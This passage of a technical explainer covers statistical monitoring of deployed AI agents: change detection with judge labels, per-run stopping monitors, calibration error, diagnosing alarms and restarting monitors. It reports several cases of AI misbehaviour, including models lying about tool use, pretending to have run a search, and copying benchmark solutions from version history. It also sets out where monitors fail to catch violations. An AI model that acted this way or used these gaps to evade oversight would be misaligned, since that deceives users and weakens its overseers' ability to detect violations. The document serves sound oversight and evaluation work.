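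In its main language-model experiment, PPRM monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions from several benchmarks, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per round. From round 200 the questions became much harder, and at round 280 the average error rate passed the limit. PPRM raised the alarm near round 500, compared with round 530 for the same kind of monitor using human labels alone. PPRM therefore cut the delay after round 280 from 250 rounds to 220, or by 12%.

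A better judge saved more time:

| Judge | Alarm with a fixed weight of 1 | Alarm with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | round 528 | round 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | round 519 | round 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | round 492 | round 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | round 486 | round 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | round 461 | round 450 |

With the weakest judge and a fixed weight, the judge's labels barely reduced the number of human labels needed. Using automatic labels alone was even worse. In a separate experiment on images, a monitor that did so failed to raise the alarm during the test.

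These delays depend on a generous allowance for false alarms. The chance of ever raising one could be as high as 25%, with 5% allowed for errors in estimating the normal error rate and 20% for the monitoring itself. In an approximation from the appendix, the delay is proportional to ln(1/allowance), so reducing the 20% to 5% would make the delay about 86% longer.

PPRM probably raises false alarms far less often than its allowance permits. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tests the Python library's own version of PPRM on 250 simulated streams, each with 100 batches of 160 units. In each batch, 40 units had human labels. The true error rate was 30% and the limit was 35%. PPRM raised almost no false alarms despite an allowance of 20%, whereas checking a new interval for each batch raised them more often than the allowance. The margin in step 3 is therefore wider than necessary,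 which causes some of the delay in detecting a rise.

The coding agent's operator would gain less from PPRM than these experiments suggest. The simulated judge's labels had a correlation of 0.85 with the truth, but Judge A's have a correlation of only 0.52 when violations occur in 1% of sessions. Using the judge's labels also widens the range of possible estimates, as the −0.8 above shows, so the method needs a larger margin. With Judge A's error rates and 15 unlabelled sessions for each labelled one, the appendix's approximation gives a delay only about 6% shorter than with human labels alone.

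Like any monitor of the average rate, PPRM is slow to detect a rise after a long period of few violations. In the experiment, harder questions arrived after 200 rounds, and the average took another 80 rounds to pass the limit. If they had arrived after 2,000 rounds, the average would have taken about 800. An operator who expects sudden changes would do better with a restarting statistic.

### When to ask for labels

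Reading a fixed 5% of sessions is simple, but most of the labels come from periods when nothing is wrong. The operator could instead read few sessions by default and many when recent labels suggest a problem.

One such rule, called DE-CuSum, pauses labelling whenever the CUSUM would fall below zero. For the coding agent, reviewers read one session and, if it is compliant, skip the next 62. If it contains a violation, they read every session until enough compliant ones have offset the violation. At the tolerated rate, they read about 5% of sessions on average. When the rate rises to 1%, the alarm still takes about 1,480 labels, but they come from about 13,500 sessions instead of 29,500, so the average delay falls from three weeks to nine or ten days.

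The workload is much less even, though. At the tolerated rate, reviewers find a violation that starts one of these intensive periods about three times a month. Each period takes about 450 labels on average, nearly a week's work, and the sessions to be labelled arrive in less than a day. The operator either needs reviewers available at short notice or has to accept a longer delay.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how fast any rule of this kind could be. The paper is a recent preprint by a single author, who discloses using language models to help develop the proofs and program the experiments, so its results need independent checking. Its main theorem covers every rule that decides when to label only from its own past labels. If such a rule labels a share *b* of sessions while all is well, its worst-case delay is at least about

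ln(*A*)/*h* + 1/*b*.

Here *A* is the threshold, and it limits false alarms through the same *t*/*b* condition that Ramdas describes. The first term is the time needed to collect evidence even if reviewers label every session after the change. The second is the wait for the next label. For example, if the rule is to label every hundredth session and the change comes just after a label, the next 99 sessions provide no evidence.

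The theorem needs a limit on early false alarms, because a limit on the average run length alone would allow an absurd workaround. Cao describes a monitor that raises the alarm immediately with probability 1 − *b*, where *b* is the label budget. Otherwise, it uses a higher threshold and labels every session, so it never has to wait for a label. This monitor meets the budget on average and has a long average run length, but with a 5% budget it would raise a false alarm immediately 95% of the time.

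For the coding agent, the 1/*b* term is 20 sessions, or about 20 minutes of traffic. It would match the 1,480 sessions needed for evidence only if reviewers read about seven sessions a week. However, simple rules take much longer than the bound. In Cao's simulations, the extra delay of the best label-history rule was 33 to 39 times 1/*b*. For the coding agent, DE-CuSum's extra delay is about 12,000 sessions, or 600 times 1/*b*. Even after the rate has doubled, a single session that reviewers check is compliant 99 times out of 100, so the rule usually goes back to skipping sessions. It is an open question whether a more sophisticated rule could come close to the bound.

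### Labelling after a change in inputs

The operator can also watch what users ask for, which needs no human labels. Cao's input-triggered rule compares the average inputs in each block of sessions with those from a normal period. If they differ enough, reviewers label every session in the next block. The operator sets the trigger so that, when nothing has changed, it selects a share *b* of blocks by chance. A change in inputs cannot raise the alarm by itself, because the alarm depends only on the labels.

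This separation matters because a change in inputs may do no harm. Cao tested the rule on census survey data, using a model that predicted people's income and had learned from Californian records. The limit on its error rate was 20.1%:

| Place | Size of the change in inputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0.02 | 17.1% |
| Washington, DC | 0.76 | 14.9% |
| South Dakota | 0.68 | 27.8% |

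The inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington and South Dakota, but the model became more accurate in one and much less accurate in the other. A monitor that tracked only input changes would have flagged both as failures.

When both the inputs and the error rate changed, the input trigger was very effective. When Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs, it mostly failed. A hybrid rule that split the labels between the input trigger and a label-history rule handled both. With a budget of 0.5%, the average delays were:

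| Change | Label-history rule | Input trigger | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from South Dakota | 6,800 | 1,225 | 1,253 |
| Same inputs, error rate raised to 27.0% | 8,417 | at least 171,000 | 16,151 |

In the second row, the input trigger failed to raise the alarm within 200,000 rounds in 316 of 500 runs. The hybrid took nearly twice as long as the label-history rule because only half its budget went to that rule. This delay still seems reasonable given that the hybrid protects against both kinds of change. A new version of the coding agent could easily become more careless while users keep making the same requests.

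The trigger's main weakness is that a harmless change can make it request almost every label. On the data from Washington, where the model had improved, the trigger requested more than 99.7% of all labels at every budget that Cao tried. The budget applies only while inputs look normal, and they never did after the move to Washington. If a new group of customers had the same effect on the coding agent, reviewers would have to label nearly 10,000 sessions a week instead of 500.

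Cao partly remedies this by treating the new inputs as normal once the labels show that the error rate is within the limit. With a budget of 0.5%, this reduced labelling in Washington to 1.9% of rounds overall and 0.4% by the end. Cao tested the method only on the income data, and it needs at least 2,000 labels before each reset. It would probably need many more for violation rates near 0.5%, since it takes hundreds of clean sessions just to rule out a rate of 1%.

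The judge's flags could also trigger extra human labelling. False flags would then lead to some unnecessary labelling but not to false alarms. Judge A would be a slow trigger, because its flag count rises so little when violations double. Judge B would give a clearer signal. Cao's guarantee of fast detection covers only large, sudden changes in the inputs, so it offers little assurance for signals this weak.

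### Choosing which sessions to label

The choice of which sessions to label matters as well as the number. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for choosing from a fixed pool, such as all the questions in a benchmark. A cheaper model first predicts the result for every unit in the pool. The method then repeatedly draws a unit at random, favouring those where the prediction is most likely to be wrong, and obtains its true label. To keep the estimate correct on average, it divides each difference between label and prediction by the probability of drawing that unit. Every unit keeps some minimum chance of selection, because no weighting can correct for units that could never be drawn. The method uses the results to compute a confidence sequence, so the operator can stop labelling as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

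*CELEUS* tested this on three language benchmarks, stopping when the interval was five percentage points wide. Its method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method with uniform sampling. Most of that reduction came from how it builds the interval. A version with the same intervals but no predictions or active selection needed 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard method, and the full method needed 18% to 37% fewer than that version.

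Active selection may help more when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers can label 1,100 sessions from a week in which 1% of the agent's sessions contain violations. If they read all 288 sessions that Judge A flagged and a random 812 of the others, and weight the results accordingly, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for a simple random sample and 0.26 for tuned PPI. Reviewers would need to read a simple random sample of about 4,700 sessions to reach 0.14.

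This design is weakest at detecting violations that the judge misses. The 812 unflagged sessions contain fewer than one violation on average, and in about 43% of weeks reviewers would find none. Each one they do find counts as about 12 violations, so the weekly estimate can jump. If an update caused a new kind of violation that Judge A never flags, the operator would have to detect it from these sessions, about as quickly as with ordinary random sampling.

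A fixed pool also can't show a change while it is happening. *CELEUS* leaves changing data to future work, so the coding agent's operator would have to treat each week's sessions as a separate pool and pass the weekly estimates to a change detector. The detector's threshold would have to account for the unequal weights, because otherwise a single missed violation that counts as 12 could set off the alarm.

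## Stopping a single run before a violation

By the time a CUSUM detects that the coding agent's violation rate has doubled, the agent has committed about 295 violations. The operator could prevent some of them by watching each run (one session, from the first command to the last) and stopping it before the agent does harm. In a typical design, another model scores the work after every command, and the monitor uses the scores so far to stop the run or let it continue.

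The monitor's statistical guarantee applies across many runs and usually limits the share of compliant runs it stops. It does not give the chance that a particular stopped run would have broken the constraint. Suppose the monitor stops 5% of compliant runs and 80% of those that would break the constraint. In a week of 10,000 runs, 100 of which would break it, the monitor stops 495 compliant runs and 80 violating ones, so only 14% of its stops prevent a violation. If it caught the same 80 but stopped only 0.1% of compliant runs, that share would be 89%.

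### Turning step scores into a test

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, designed a test of this kind for agents that solve problems, where a failed run is one that ends in a wrong answer. The coding agent's operator could use it with violating runs in place of failed ones. It has three steps:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes, and have a verifier (a model that rates work in progress) score each run after every step.
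2. For each step number, fit a logistic regression that estimates the probability of failure from all the scores so far. Convert that probability into a density ratio, which is how many times likelier those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
3. In a new run, update the ratio after every step and stop the run if the ratio reaches a threshold.

The conversion in step 2 is

ratio = [P(failure) / P(success), given the scores] × [share of successful runs / share of failed runs].

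If 1% of the coding agent's runs violate a constraint and the regression gives one run a 17% chance of violating, the ratio is (0.17/0.83) × (0.99/0.01), or about 20.

The ratio is an e-process, like the gambler's wealth in the earlier tests. If the ratios were exact, a threshold of 1/α would therefore stop at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long they lasted. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. The run in the example would stop there, although it still has an 83% chance of being compliant.

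The ratios are only estimates, though, and few runs last long enough to need protection against endless checking. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore usually recommend setting the threshold from data. They set aside calibration runs, record the highest ratio each successful run reached, and choose a threshold that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a share α of successful runs should reach. For 95% confidence, the number of successful calibration runs *n* must satisfy (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, the same condition as for a clean sample. An α of 5% requires at least 59 successful runs, and an α of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

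Sadhuka and colleagues show that stopping a run when the verifier's estimated chance of success falls below α can stop too many runs that would have succeeded, even if the estimates are accurate. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. A rule that stops every run with a chance of 1% or less stops the whole first group, which would have produced about half of all successes.

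*E-valuator*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, reports tests on six datasets and three agents. Two datasets contain mathematics problems (GSM8k and MATH), three contain questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro), and the last contains chess games between people, with a chess engine as the verifier. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 50% on wrong stops, the results were:

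| Rule | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, threshold from data | 81% | 48% |
| Density ratio, threshold 1/α | 62% | 21% |
| Recalibrated verifier score alone | 84% | 61% |

Only the verifier score, used on its own, exceeded the limit. A limit of 50% would be useless for the coding agent because it would let the monitor stop almost 5,000 harmless runs a week. Even when the aim was to save computation, stopping runs reduced the share of MATH problems solved from 58% to 50%, while saving 19% of the text the agent would have generated. With the verifier scores alone, the agent had to generate more than 95% of the text to reach the same 50%.

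The threshold of 1/α did not keep within strict limits on the chess games, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratios over long games. A couple of hundred calibration runs were enough on the other tasks, where failures were common. The same number of runs from the coding agent would include about two violations, far too few to fit the regressions.

### A single threshold

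Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a much simpler rule, which stops a run the first time its safety score falls below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe runs but also stops more safe ones, so they choose the highest threshold that satisfies the limit. If a threshold would stop *k* of the *n* safe runs in the calibration set, it is acceptable when

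(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

This keeps wrong stops within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version replaces the left-hand side with an upper confidence bound. For a limit of 0.1%, even the first version needs 999 compliant runs.

The operator can also reverse the calculation to limit the share of violating runs that the monitor misses, which *E-valuator* cannot do. A 10% limit requires at least nine violating runs in the calibration set. At a violation rate of 1%, finding nine takes about 900 random sessions from the coding agent. The reversed calculation does not limit how often the monitor stops a run wrongly.

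Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of them, and a small Mistral model, which solves 26%. The stricter version of the single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the density ratio with a threshold set from data. The density ratio with a threshold of 1/α caught more of them under strict limits, but on the Mistral model it exceeded limits of 5% and 10%.

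The single threshold also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. Part of this advantage may arise because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches some difficult cases near the end will have a longer average delay, even if it stops the easy ones just as early.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. With a limit near 30%, monitors that used a dedicated verifier caught more than 90% of the Mistral model's wrong solutions, while those that used the model's own confidence in its words caught about 50%. In tests on harmful text, the monitors caught nearly everything with a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% of successful attacks at any limit with Llama Guard, a general safety model.

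### Predicting a violation from the agent's state

A third approach uses a Markov model, which describes a run as a series of moves between a few states and assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. Dhodapkar and Pishori assign each step one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They count how often agents move from one level to another in recorded runs.

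At the second level, "mild", an agent moves straight to a violation in 13% of steps, stays at "mild" in 74%, and moves to "elevated", where the chance of a violation is 7% a step, in another 13%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235,

or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses a separate model for each of the four task types and intervenes when the five-step probability is too high.

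On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language-model judge that looked at one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When Dhodapkar and Pishori showed the judge the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of safe runs.

However, task type alone could explain the monitor's result. A rule that stopped every data handling run and every research and communication run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full dataset (97%) and stopped 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The test runs had roughly the same mix of types and outcomes, so the rule should do about as well on them as the monitor did. An operator can't use this rule, because it would shut down two whole categories of work. A fairer test of the monitor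 would compare violating and safe runs of the same type.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, learn a similar model from 30 recorded runs per task and intervene when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. They tested it on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

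| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

Without a monitor, every run seems to have ended either in a violation or in safe completion. With a stopping threshold of 0.5, unsafe runs fell by 19 percentage points and completed runs by 18, so about half of the stopped runs would have been unsafe. If runs had been stopped at random, 41% of them would have been unsafe, so the model was only slightly better than chance at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. Warnings worked much better, because an agent that receives one can change course and still finish the task.

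Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. It raised alarms on 75% of safe drives at a threshold of 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7, which also gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

### Wrong labels on the calibration runs

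All of these monitors learn from labelled runs. Suppose Judge A labels 10,000 calibration runs, 100 of which are violations. As before, it flags 288 runs and labels the other 9,712 compliant, including ten that are violations.

When the operator limits how often the monitor may wrongly stop a run, the stopping threshold depends on the scores of runs labelled compliant. Missed violations among these runs usually have bad scores, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The monitor stays within the limit but catches fewer violations. Ten missed violations among 9,712 runs labelled compliant hardly matter at a 5% limit. At a 0.1% limit, the monitor may stop only about ten of those runs, and the missed violations could account for all of them.

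False flags are more dangerous because they remove compliant runs from the calculation. This does no harm if the judge's mistakes are independent of the verifier's scores. But if both are language models, they may well make mistakes on the same compliant runs. In the worst case, the 198 compliant runs that Judge A wrongly flagged are the 198 with the worst scores. A threshold that stops 0.1% of the remaining compliant runs then stops those 198 as well, for a total of 2.1% of all compliant runs, which is 21 times the limit. Even then, the true rate of wrong stops is guaranteed to exceed the limit by no more than about the judge's FPR.

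A limit on missed violations is more fragile because it depends on the 288 runs labelled violating, and more than two thirds of those labels are wrong. A 10% limit allows the monitor to miss about 28 of these runs. If all 28 were real violations, it would miss 31% of the 90 that Judge A found. Real violations probably score worse than false flags. If so, the monitor would catch nearly all of them, but it would still have to stop at least 170 of the 198 harmless runs to stay within the limit.

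Mislabelled runs also weaken *E-valuator*'s density ratio. The "violating" group consists mostly of ordinary runs, so if Judge A's mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the two groups look more alike than they are. The true ratio would then have to reach about 66 before the estimated ratio reached 20. With a threshold of 1/α, the limit on wrong stops would still hold almost exactly, but the monitor would react later and miss more violations. Reviewers can remove most of these problems by reading the 288 flagged runs and correcting their labels.

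The Markov monitors don't guarantee any particular rate of wrong stops, so wrong labels just change the probabilities they calculate. Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels don't distinguish leaks from emails with the sensitive details removed. If such emails made up a third of the recorded moves from "mild" to a violation, the true chance of that move per step would be about 9% instead of 13%, and the monitor would intervene too early. The same labels may have made the judge look worse than it was, because correctly letting such an email pass would count as missing a violation.

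### Short runs leave little time for evidence

A change detector can collect evidence from thousands of sessions, but a monitor of a single run has only the steps before the violation. To reach a threshold of 20 in 50 steps, the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 1.06 per step on average. The required factor is 1.89 for 4.7 steps, the average length of a HotpotQA run, and 3.5 for 2.4 steps, the average for MedQA. Limiting wrong stops to 0.1% raises the threshold to 1,000, which requires a factor of almost 18 per step in an average MedQA run.

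Sadhuka and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With the limit at 50%, the threshold of 1/α stopped 21% of successful HotpotQA runs but only 4.5% of the shorter MedQA runs. The two tasks also used different agents, so run length may not explain the whole difference. A threshold set from data recovers some of the lost detection because it allows only for run lengths that occur in practice.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, let the threshold change during a run of known length in control systems such as drones. The operator can start with a high threshold and lower it gradually towards 1/α, which preserves the limit on wrong stops. A threshold that favours early detection allows more wrong stops, and neither choice adds evidence.

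The coding agent's sessions are longer, at about 50 commands, but the length helps only if something looks wrong before a forbidden deletion. When a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent may list the branches, which is harmless, and delete them on the shared server with its next command. A statistical test can gather little evidence from one harmless step.

For violations like this, the operator needs controls that do not depend on accumulating evidence. A fixed rule can block any deletion on the shared server until the log contains an approval. It is better to give the agent credentials that do not allow such deletions, because this also covers scripts and commands that the rule's author did not think of. The statistical monitor is then most useful for constraints that no fixed rule captures, such as not revealing confidential information in a summary. *Limits of Statistical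 Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* finds that a stricter test before release cannot restrain an attacker who waits until afterwards. In the same paper, continued monitoring with the power to withdraw permission cut violations by about two thirds but also reduced the number of tasks carried out.

### What stopped runs do to the violation rate

Once the monitor stops a run, nobody knows how it would have ended. The monitor from the start of this section stops 80% of violating runs and 5% of compliant ones. If the agent would violate in 1% of runs, the monitor prevents 80 of the week's 100 violations, and reviewers who label every session correctly find a rate of 0.2%. If the agent gets worse and would violate in 2% of runs, they find 0.4%, which is still within the tolerated rate.

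The 0.4% correctly measures the damage done, but it doesn't show how much the operator now depends on the monitor. If an update changed how the agent works so that the monitor caught only 40% of violating runs, the rate would rise to 1.2%. Counting every stop as a violation would be no better, because it would give 5.95% when the underlying rate is 1%, and the figure would change whenever the operator adjusted the threshold.

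In Wang and colleagues' results, the rate of unsafe behaviour depends heavily on how stopped runs are counted. They report that the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, from 40.6% of runs to 2.6%, but this counts as safe the 87% of runs that neither finished nor became unsafe. Of the runs that either finished or became unsafe, 20% were unsafe.

To estimate the underlying rate, the operator can let a random tenth of the runs that the monitor would have stopped continue to the end. In the example, that is about 58 of 575 runs, of which eight will violate on average. Each of the eight counts as ten because only a tenth of the runs were allowed to continue. Adding the 20 violations that the monitor missed gives an estimate of 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The standard error from sampling is about 0.25 percentage points, so the operator would need several weeks of data or a larger share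 of the stopped runs to tell 1% from 0.5% reliably.

This deletes eight branches a week, which may be acceptable because branches can be restored. When the damage would be irreversible, the operator should instead replay the stopped runs in a copy of the system, starting from the moment of the stop. Replays do no damage, so the operator can replay all 575 and avoid sampling error. The agent may choose different commands in a replay than it would have in the original run, but this does not bias the rate as long as the copy behaves like the real system. Simulating the user is harder, because the agent may ask for approval and somebody then has to supply a realistic answer.

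The operator also needs these outcomes to recalibrate the monitor. A calibration set of only finished runs lacks the compliant runs with the worst scores, because the monitor stopped them. If each new threshold is set to stop 5% of the compliant runs that remain, the second threshold would stop 9.75% of all compliant runs and the tenth would stop 40%. Including the randomly continued or replayed runs, with the right weights, prevents this drift.

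## Finding the cause of an alarm and reporting the rate

Suppose the operator monitors the coding agent through Judge A's flags, and the count rises from its usual 244 in 10,000 sessions to 294. With the error rates measured at calibration, the corrected violation rate is 1.07%, more than twice the tolerated rate. But the agent may be no worse than before. If Judge A's FPR has moved from 2% to 2.5% while violations have stayed at 0.5%, the flag rate is

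0.90 × 0.005 + 0.025 × 0.995 = 0.0294,

or 2.94%, which is higher than the 2.88% that a real doubling of violations would produce.

| In 10,000 sessions | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 45 | 199 | 244 | 18% |
| Violations double to 1% | 90 | 198 | 288 | 31% |
| FPR rises to 2.5% | 45 | 249 | 294 | 15% |

A monitor that bets on these flags would take about 7,790 sessions on average to raise an alarm after the doubling, but only about 6,200 after the change in the false positive rate.

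An alarm may mean that the agent is breaking its constraint more often, that users are asking for different things, or that the judge is labelling the same sessions differently. Withdrawing an update to the agent would be pointless if an update to the judge caused the alarm. Checking the judge first makes sense because it takes no human labels.

### Has the judge changed?

The operator keeps a fixed set of old sessions and the verdicts Judge A gave at the time, then runs the judge on them again. If the set is a normal week's 10,000 sessions, the change in FPR would raise the number of flagged sessions from 244 to about 294. Counts from two separate weeks would typically differ by about 23 through chance alone, but when the same sessions are rerun, only changed verdicts affect the difference. If 60 sessions gain a flag and 10 lose one, the net rise of 50 has a standard error of √70, or about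 8. A set of 1,000 sessions would show a net rise of only about five, which is hard to tell from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

The rerun should start from the raw logs, because the software around the judge can also change the verdicts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model appeared to present made-up facts as true more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations caused false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. Weng and colleagues lost 55 of 300 sessions for one judge because their program could not parse that judge's answers. If a monitor treats unparseable answers as "not flagged", a change in the judge's formatting can lower the flag rate.

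Replacing the judge with a better one causes the same problem. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of conversations and found that the more capable ones caught more misbehaviour. Suppose the operator replaces Judge B with one with the same FPR but a TPR of 0.90 instead of 0.60. If the violation rate stays at 0.5%, flags rise from 50 to 65 per 10,000 sessions. Anyone still using Judge B's error rates would conclude that the violation rate had risen to 0.75%.

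If the rerun shows that the judge has changed, the operator should relabel every session since the change with the old version and see whether the alarm remains. It may well remain, since the agent can change in the same week as the judge. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the operator has to measure the new version's TPR and FPR.

This check is worth running every week, with or without an alarm. If violations doubled just as Judge A's FPR fell from 2% to 1.56%, the flag count would stay at 244 and the monitor would miss the rise.

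### Reading flagged and unflagged sessions

Judge A's error rates can change even if it labels every old session as before. Suppose a tenth of the sessions now come from new customers whose way of working causes the judge to wrongly flag 7% of their compliant sessions. The overall FPR then rises from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 7% = 2.5%, and rerunning the judge on old sessions won't reveal the increase.

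Reviewers can find out whether the false positive rate has risen or violations have doubled by reading a random sample of this week's flags. About 15% of the flags are real violations in the first case, and about 31% in the second. If reviewers read 100 flags and treat 23 or more real violations as evidence of a doubling, they will be wrong about 3% of the time in either case. This sample takes up a fifth of the 500 sessions they can read in a week.

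OpenAI found a misleading result of this kind before it released GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult prompts, the share of responses that passed its hate-speech check fell from 94.3% for the previous model to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

The reviewers should also read the 800 or so unflagged sessions that include a branch deletion, in case a new version of the agent breaks the constraint in ways that Judge A misses. If reviewers find no more violations than usual in either group, the agent is not the problem. The operator can then update the FPR used in the correction, or rewrite the judge's prompt to deal with the new customers and measure both error rates again.

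### Is it the agent or the traffic?

If reviewers confirm that violations have doubled, the agent may still be no more careless than before. In the earlier example, all of its violations happened in sessions where users asked it to tidy up branches:

| | Clean-up sessions | Violations | Rate in clean-up sessions | Rate in all 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
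| More clean-up requests | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1% |
| A more careless agent | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1% |

The operator can count clean-up requests without any labels. When there are several task types, a useful summary is the average of their current rates, weighted by the old mix of tasks. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. It gives 0.5% for the second row and 1% for the third.

In the third row's case, the operator should withdraw the update that made the agent careless. In the second row's case, withdrawing the update would achieve nothing, but somebody still has to restore twice as many branches as before. A better response is to make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything on the shared server.

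Task types are a crude way to describe traffic, and the operator can get a more direct answer by running the new agent on old requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and labelled the replies with a fixed judge. After GPT-5.4's release they applied the same judge to its real conversations. For two kinds of misbehaviour, the rates per 100,000 turns were:

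| | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The model seems to account for nearly all of the rise in lying about tools, since GPT-5.4 lied about them almost as often on the old traffic as on the new. However, the same judge produced all three figures. If GPT-5.4's style misled the judge, both figures for GPT-5.4 would be too high, so human labels are still necessary.

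The second row shows how a replay can fail. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error in this row to differences between their test environment and the live system. Replaying the same requests with both the old and new versions of the coding agent would be safer, because faults in the test environment would then affect both.

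They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison. A difference in the rate between two weeks is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has changed.

### Failures that nobody listed

The agent may also have started doing something that no constraint describes. OpenAI tested its monitor for internal coding agents on this problem by removing each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4.

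To find failures that weren't already listed, Sheahan used OpenAI's models to search for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then to try to identify what the assistant had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, the user complained after the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, when the user may have meant only certain cells. The complaint brought the mistake to light.

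The search can't measure a rate, though. If users' moods worsened in a tenth of conversations, and violations were twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations would contain only 18% of all violations.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) instead compares two groups of agent runs. A language model summarises every action, a program places similar summaries close together on a map, and people inspect the areas where one group has far more actions than the other. The coding agent's operator could compare runs from the weeks before and after an alarm. Using this method, Zhong and colleagues discovered that agents on a coding benchmark called Commit0 were copying solutions from the version history. One model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the maintainers removed the history.

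In tests of this method, people would reach the first confirmed case 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading actions in random order. The misbehaviour in these tests was common, since reading in random order took 6 to 91 actions on average to reach a case. Rarer misbehaviour, such as an unauthorised deletion in one command out of 10,000, might not stand out on the map.

### Restarting the monitor

Before restarting, the operator should freeze the judge by saving the prompt and the parsing rule under version numbers and using a dated version of the model, because a provider can redirect a general name to a newer model. Weng and colleagues propose publishing these details on a "Judge Card", along with the number of reruns and the date of the last audit. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders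 and datasets change. An operator who keeps the old sessions can relabel them with each new version of the judge to keep the series comparable.

As with Wald's test, each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator resets the gambler's wealth to 1 and keeps the threshold at 20.

If the judge caused the alarm, the operator can recompute the wealth from the relabelled sessions and continue from there. The relabelling must cover every session since the judge changed, and each stake must still depend only on earlier labels. The test then remains one uninterrupted game, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within 5%. For a planned change of judge, the operator also carries the wealth over and adjusts the limit on the flag rate to the new TPR and FPR.

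If the agent caused the alarm and the operator has since repaired the agent, a new game is appropriate, because the old wealth reflects the agent's behaviour before the repair. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, the operator can divide that 5% among the games in advance. Williams and colleagues divided a 5% allowance for a different purpose, to cover up to ten unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. If ten games had 0.5% each, every game would need a wealth of 200 to raise an alarm, which would take about 2,730 perfectly labelled sessions at a 1% violation rate.

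The operator could also give 2.5% to the first run and halve the share for each run after that, so the allowance never runs out. The first run would need a wealth of 40 and about 1,900 sessions, but the tenth would need a wealth of 20,480 and about 5,100 sessions. This seems the better choice if restarts are rare.

A CUSUM doesn't need any of this, because its average run length already allows for restarts. The operator resets the total to zero after each alarm.

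### What developers publish

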